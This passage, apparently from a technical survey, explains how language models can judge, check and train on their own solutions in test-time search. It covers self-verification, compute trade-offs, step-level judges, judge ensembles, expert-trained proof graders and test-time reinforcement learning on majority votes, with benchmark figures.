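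The model can also read several of its earlier solutions and write new ones that combine them, without scoring anything, but this can spread mistakes too. Buvanesh and colleagues ran ten rounds of this with GPT-OSS-20B on programming problems, and final accuracy was 6 points lower with 128 solutions per round than with 8. On one problem, 5.8% of the first solutions failed because they tried to call a testing tool that wasn't available. By the last round, 40% did. When the model scored its solutions after each round and passed on only the better half, such attempts almost disappeared and accuracy on that problem rose from 40% to 87%. The model could detect this mistake when scoring solutions, even though it copied the mistake when combining them without scoring.

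## What raises the level at which self-generated rewards stall?

The ceiling on a search with self-generated rewards rises if the judge accepts fewer wrong answers or stops repeating the same mistakes, or if the model solves the problem more often. In the earlier example with a ceiling of 63%, halving the number of wrong answers the judge accepts would raise the ceiling to 77%, and doubling how often the model is right would raise it to 86%. Judging for longer and training on the model's own votes only use information the model already has. Program tests, expert grades and other judges add new information, so they more reliably correct a mistake that the model makes every time.

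### Reasoning before judging

Models that reason at length tend to accept fewer wrong answers. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) built a test from difficult cases left over from their own searches. GPT-4o barely distinguished right solutions from wrong ones, accepting 76.5% of the right ones and 69% of the wrong ones. The early reasoning model o1-preview accepted all of the right ones and 31% of the wrong ones. On a problem that a model solves 30% of the time, these rates would give a ceiling of 32% with GPT-4o's verdicts and 58% with o1-preview's.

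A model can also check the same solution many times. Zhao and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro write 200 solutions to each problem and check each solution up to 50 times. In every check, the model first rewrote the solution as a theorem with supporting lemmas and then looked for errors. If the best solutions had nearly equal scores but different answers, the model compared them in pairs. The table shows the number of problems solved.

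| Test | Problems | One attempt | Majority vote of 200 | Model's own checks | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, second exam | 15 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 11 |
| MATH | 500 | 426 | 460 | 467 | 495 |
| LiveBench Math | 200 | 104 | 118 | 135 | 164 |
| LiveBench Reasoning | 140 | 63 | 75 | 97 | 137 |

Each figure comes from a single run, so the four extra AIME problems are weak evidence, but the 22 extra reasoning puzzles are unlikely to be luck. On one AIME problem, only one of the 200 solutions was right, and 124 shared the same wrong answer. The checks scored the right solution at 98% and the common wrong answer at 36% or less, so they identified a correct answer that voting would have missed.

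The pairwise comparisons mattered most on MATH. Without them, the checks picked 457 right answers, slightly fewer than the vote did. Two solutions with different answers must diverge somewhere, and the point where they diverge shows the model where to look for an error.

Buvanesh and colleagues found a similar benefit when a model scored random groups of four solutions together instead of scoring each one alone. Grouping reduced ranking bias, which averaging repeated scores can't remove. On mathematics and puzzles, the best accuracy was 2 to 7 points higher than with the strongest rival method. On programming problems there was no clear gain, and groups of eight increased the bias.

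### Should compute go to attempts or checks?

Checking can take far more compute than solving. Zhao and colleagues estimate that checking each of 200 solutions to an AIME problem 50 times takes about 130 million tokens, which cost around $650 at the time. At the same price per token, writing the 200 solutions cost at most about $8.

In *When To Solve, When To Verify*, Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025) compared the two uses at equal compute. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the solutions, and a version they had trained on GPT-4o's critiques judged them. A critique was about twice as long as a solution, so one solution with 32 critiques took as much compute as 65 solutions.

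At equal numbers of solutions, the judge seemed four times as efficient as a majority vote. But with the critiques included, it needed eight times as much compute to match the vote, and 128 times as much to beat the vote's best result by 3.8%. When QwQ-32B judged its own work on the 2025 AIME, it needed 4 times as much compute to match the vote and 16 times as much for a gain of 2.5%. However, the vote had stopped improving at about 128 solutions, so checking solutions could still raise accuracy when adding more votes couldn't.

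The best number of solutions grew with the compute budget C as C^0.57, and the best number of critiques per solution grew as C^0.39. At 100 times the budget, the best allocation has about 14 times as many solutions and 6 times as many critiques of each.

*Scaling Evaluation-time Compute with Reasoning Models as Process Evaluators* (2025) seems to suggest the opposite. With similar compute, best-of-8 using reasoning models as judges beat best-of-64 using ordinary reward models by 4.3% to 6.6%. But the ordinary reward models' errors grew more harmful as the number of candidates rose, whereas Singhi and colleagues compared their judge with a majority vote, which is harder to beat when compute is limited.

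A program can also save compute by checking selectively. *Solve-Detect-Verify* (2025) monitors a reasoning trace for signs of a complete solution, then calls a judge that varies how much it reasons. It reports higher accuracy than majority voting on AIME problems while using fewer tokens.

### Step by step or as a whole?

Judging each step separately works better for finding a mistake than judging the whole solution. The reasoning-evaluator study tested this on ProcessBench. Solutions there average 7.56 steps, so judging every step once takes about as many calls as judging the whole solution eight times. The table gives scores out of 100.

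| Method | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | QwQ-32B-Preview | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole solution, once | 54.5 | 50.9 | 75.5 |
| Whole solution, vote of eight | 60.9 | 71.5 | 77.8 |
| Each step, once | 64.8 | 75.3 | 78.6 |
| Each step, with repeated votes | 73.7 | 82.4 | 82.8 |

That advantage disappeared when the same kind of judge chose among finished solutions. Judging steps took more compute but did no better than judging the whole solution. Averaging the two scores gave the best results.

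The step judge was stricter. The study examined 90 solutions that had the right answer but contained a step the judge had marked as wrong. The marked step really was wrong in 44% of them, and the rest were false alarms. Strictness hurts when there are only eight solutions to choose from, but it should help a search that can keep sampling, because a high score from the step judge was the more reliable sign of a right answer.

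These judges mostly read other models' work. When R1-Distill-Qwen-7B judged its own solutions using both step and whole-solution scores, choosing among eight solutions per problem raised the number of 2024 AIME problems it solved from 15 to between 20 and 22. Perfect choices would have solved 25. Zhao and colleagues found that splitting up a solution can hurt. When Gemini checked the pieces in separate conversations, it accepted 23% of wrong MATH solutions instead of 17%, and rejected 19% of right ones instead of 14%. In the reasoning-evaluator study, the judge could see the earlier steps when judging each new one, which may explain the different results.

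A model can also guide a search by scoring its own steps. *VReST* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) used Monte Carlo tree search on mathematics problems with images. After each step, the model estimated the probability R₁ that its sub-questions were useful and the probability R₂ that its latest answer was correct. The step's reward was √(R₁R₂), so probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 would give a reward of 0.6.

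On MathVista, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 54.6% with a single solution, 62.3% with a majority vote and 64.5% with the search. Voting among the search's best solutions raised the score to 65.4%. Of the 304 problems in MATH-Vision, a harder set, the model solved 66 with a majority vote and 86 with the search and a final vote. The search generated five candidates for every step, so some of its lead may come from generating more text.

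### Judges that make different mistakes

Asking the same model again doesn't correct the mistakes it makes consistently, but a different model may not make them. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) combined 33 reward models and language-model judges in a system called Weaver, which chose among 100 solutions by Llama-3.3-70B to each question in four question sets.

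On average, a single attempt was right 68.4% of the time, a majority vote 72.2% and Weaver 87.7%. At least one of the 100 solutions was right for 91.9% of questions. Self-verification, which uses no outside judges, scored within one percentage point of a single attempt on every question set. An unweighted average of ten leading reward models reached only 69.1%, so the weight given to each judge matters.

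Weaver estimates those weights mainly from how often the judges agree. Suppose half of all answers are right, and two judges each accept 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. If their errors are independent, both judges accept 34% of the answers. Two judges that each accepted half of the answers at random would both accept only 25%. The extra agreement shows that the first pair can distinguish right answers from wrong ones better than chance. Weaver also uses labelled questions, about 1% of the test set, to estimate how often answers are right.

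This calculation assumes that judges agree only because they recognise the truth. If two judges share a mistake, their agreement makes both look more accurate than they are. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that adding judges helped less and less, which they attribute to shared errors on hard questions. They also tried separate weights for easy and hard questions, sorting the questions by the observed ratio of right to wrong solutions. That ratio would be unknown for a new question, so any gains that depend on it would be overstated.

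Running all the judges takes a lot of compute, but a 400-million-parameter model trained to imitate Weaver's scores kept nearly all of Weaver's accuracy while using a tiny fraction of that compute.

Program tests and proof checkers add information that doesn't depend on a model's evaluation. But some wrong programs still pass their tests, and Lean, a widely used proof checker, can't process every mathematical proof. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean to help train a model to judge proofs written in ordinary language. When choosing among 16 proofs, this model picked a correct one 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random choice.

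A judge trained the same way but on PRM800K labels reached 33.2%. It accepted 79% of all proofs although only 30% were correct, so it accepted at least 70% of the wrong ones. Lean helped, but judging proofs in ordinary language remained hard for a model of this size.

### Training the judge

Expert grades can teach a model to find faults it used to miss. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) noticed that their model often marked its own proofs correct when a separate judge could easily find flaws. They had mathematicians grade proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and trained a judge with the reward 1 − |its grade − the expert's grade|.

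The judge could still give a bad proof the right grade while reporting faults that didn't exist. The team trained a second judge, again from expert grades, to check whether the reported faults existed and justified the grade. Adding this check to the first judge's reward raised the average quality of its reports from 0.85 to 0.96, as measured by the second judge, and its grades stayed as accurate as before.

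The model that writes the proofs then learned to grade itself. Its reward, apart from a formatting requirement, was

0.76 × the proof's grade + 0.24 × the quality of its self-assessment.

The model receives a reward of 0 if it calls a worthless proof perfect, 0.24 if it accurately reports that proof's faults, and 1 if it writes a perfect proof and correctly recognises it as such. This gives the model a reason to report faults honestly and a stronger reason to repair them.

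Later rounds needed fewer experts. The judge examined each new proof many times, the second judge checked the faults it reported, and a proof got a low grade only if the second judge confirmed enough of those reports. In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human grading entirely.

At test time, one model both wrote and checked the proofs. It started with 64 proofs and checked each 64 times. In every later round, it took the 64 best, paired each with eight reports of its faults and wrote 512 revisions. The search stopped after 16 rounds or when a proof passed all 64 checks.

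Requiring all 64 checks to pass can sharply raise the level at which self-generated rewards stall. Suppose a single check misses a certain flaw 90% of the time and passes a correct proof 98% of the time. A majority vote of 64 checks would almost always accept both the flawed proof and the correct one. But the flawed proof would pass all 64 checks only 0.1% of the time, while the correct one would pass them all 27% of the time. Rejecting most correct proofs is acceptable because the search can write hundreds more. The rule fails if the judge never notices the flaw, so the judge's training still matters.

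The system fully solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition on which the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded its answers to both. These results don't show how much the trained judge contributed, because training also improved the proof-writing.

Newer systems use the same approach. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) starts with 128 proofs and again checks each 64 times. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) used three versions of a Nemotron model to write, check and revise proofs, without a formal proof checker or other tools. The system scored 30 out of 42 at the 2026 IMO, reaching the gold-medal threshold.

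#### Learning values without rewards

A judge of partial solutions can also learn from what happens after each action, even if nobody says whether the task succeeded. Mendes and Ritter (2025), in *Language Models can Self-Improve at State-Value Estimation for Better Search*, did this for an agent that shops on a simulated website:

1. The agent tries several actions from a page and sees which pages they lead to.
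2. The current value model rates those new pages and explains its ratings.
3. The highest rating, reduced slightly if later results count for less, becomes the training target for the original page.
4. The value model learns to predict the best action, the page that follows, the explanation and the rating.

Training used 50 tasks and about 1,500 examples. On 500 new tasks, with GPT-3.5 proposing the actions, success rose from 26.4% with the original 8-billion-parameter value model to 36.6% with the trained one. Success was 40.6% with GPT-4o as the value model. In an ablation, training on the ratings alone raised success from 30% to 34%, and adding the predicted actions, pages and explanations raised it to 42%.

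The new information here is the website's response to each action. These responses don't show whether the model has found the right product, so if the model overrates a wrong product page, training makes it overrate the pages before it too. Further rounds of training didn't improve performance on the shopping tasks.

### Training on the model's own votes

The remaining remedy raises the chance that an attempt is right. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang et al., 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which trains the model on the test questions without their answers. The model writes 64 solutions to each question, and the most common answer becomes the label. Training uses 32 of these solutions, each of which earns a reward of 1 if it gives that answer and 0 otherwise. The process then repeats with the updated model.

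The table shows the accuracy of a single attempt before and after training.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 35.6% → 68.1% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9% → 24.0% | 32.6% → 59.3% | 55.8% → 83.2% | 33.2% → 37.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 23.3% → 32.3% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9% → 46.7% | 57.8% → 69.1% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |

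An ordinary majority vote would have produced part of each gain, but Zuo and colleagues report that the trained models outperformed the original model's vote. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the AMC problems, the accuracy of both single attempts and a vote among 16 solutions kept rising during training.

This is possible because questions share methods. Suppose the right answer leads by 45% to 35% on question A and trails by the same margin on question B. Training on A strengthens a method that works. If that method also helps on B, the right answer may overtake the wrong one there, and B's next label will be correct. But until then, training on B rewards the wrong answer, so the outcome depends on which effect is faster. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one benchmark improved its results on the others, so the gains did carry over between questions.

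If the wrong answer remains the most common, training does more damage than voting because it makes the right answer rarer. After a vote, the right answer is still among the samples, where a better judge could find it. The method also had little useful signal to learn from on GPQA, where Qwen2.5-Math-7B started close to the 25% expected from guessing and got slightly worse.

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes wrong labels caused by an unlucky sample, which more samples would fix, from those caused by the model's most common answer being wrong.

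Several newer methods try to avoid training on doubtful votes. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) adds the model's confidence in its tokens to the vote count. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) treats an answer as right only if agreement is strong, and labels some answers as wrong so training can discourage them. *SelectTTRL* (2026) leaves the vote unchanged and selects which questions to train on.

According to *MS-TTRL* (2026), most such methods still depend on how often the model gives each answer. They can reject the most common answer if it appears in only 40% of the samples, but a wrong answer that appears in 90% will pass even a strict agreement test. The model can correct that answer only by learning from other questions or through an external check. TTT-Discover also updates the model at test time, but its reward comes from running each program, so a bad result can't score well just because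 the model produces it often.
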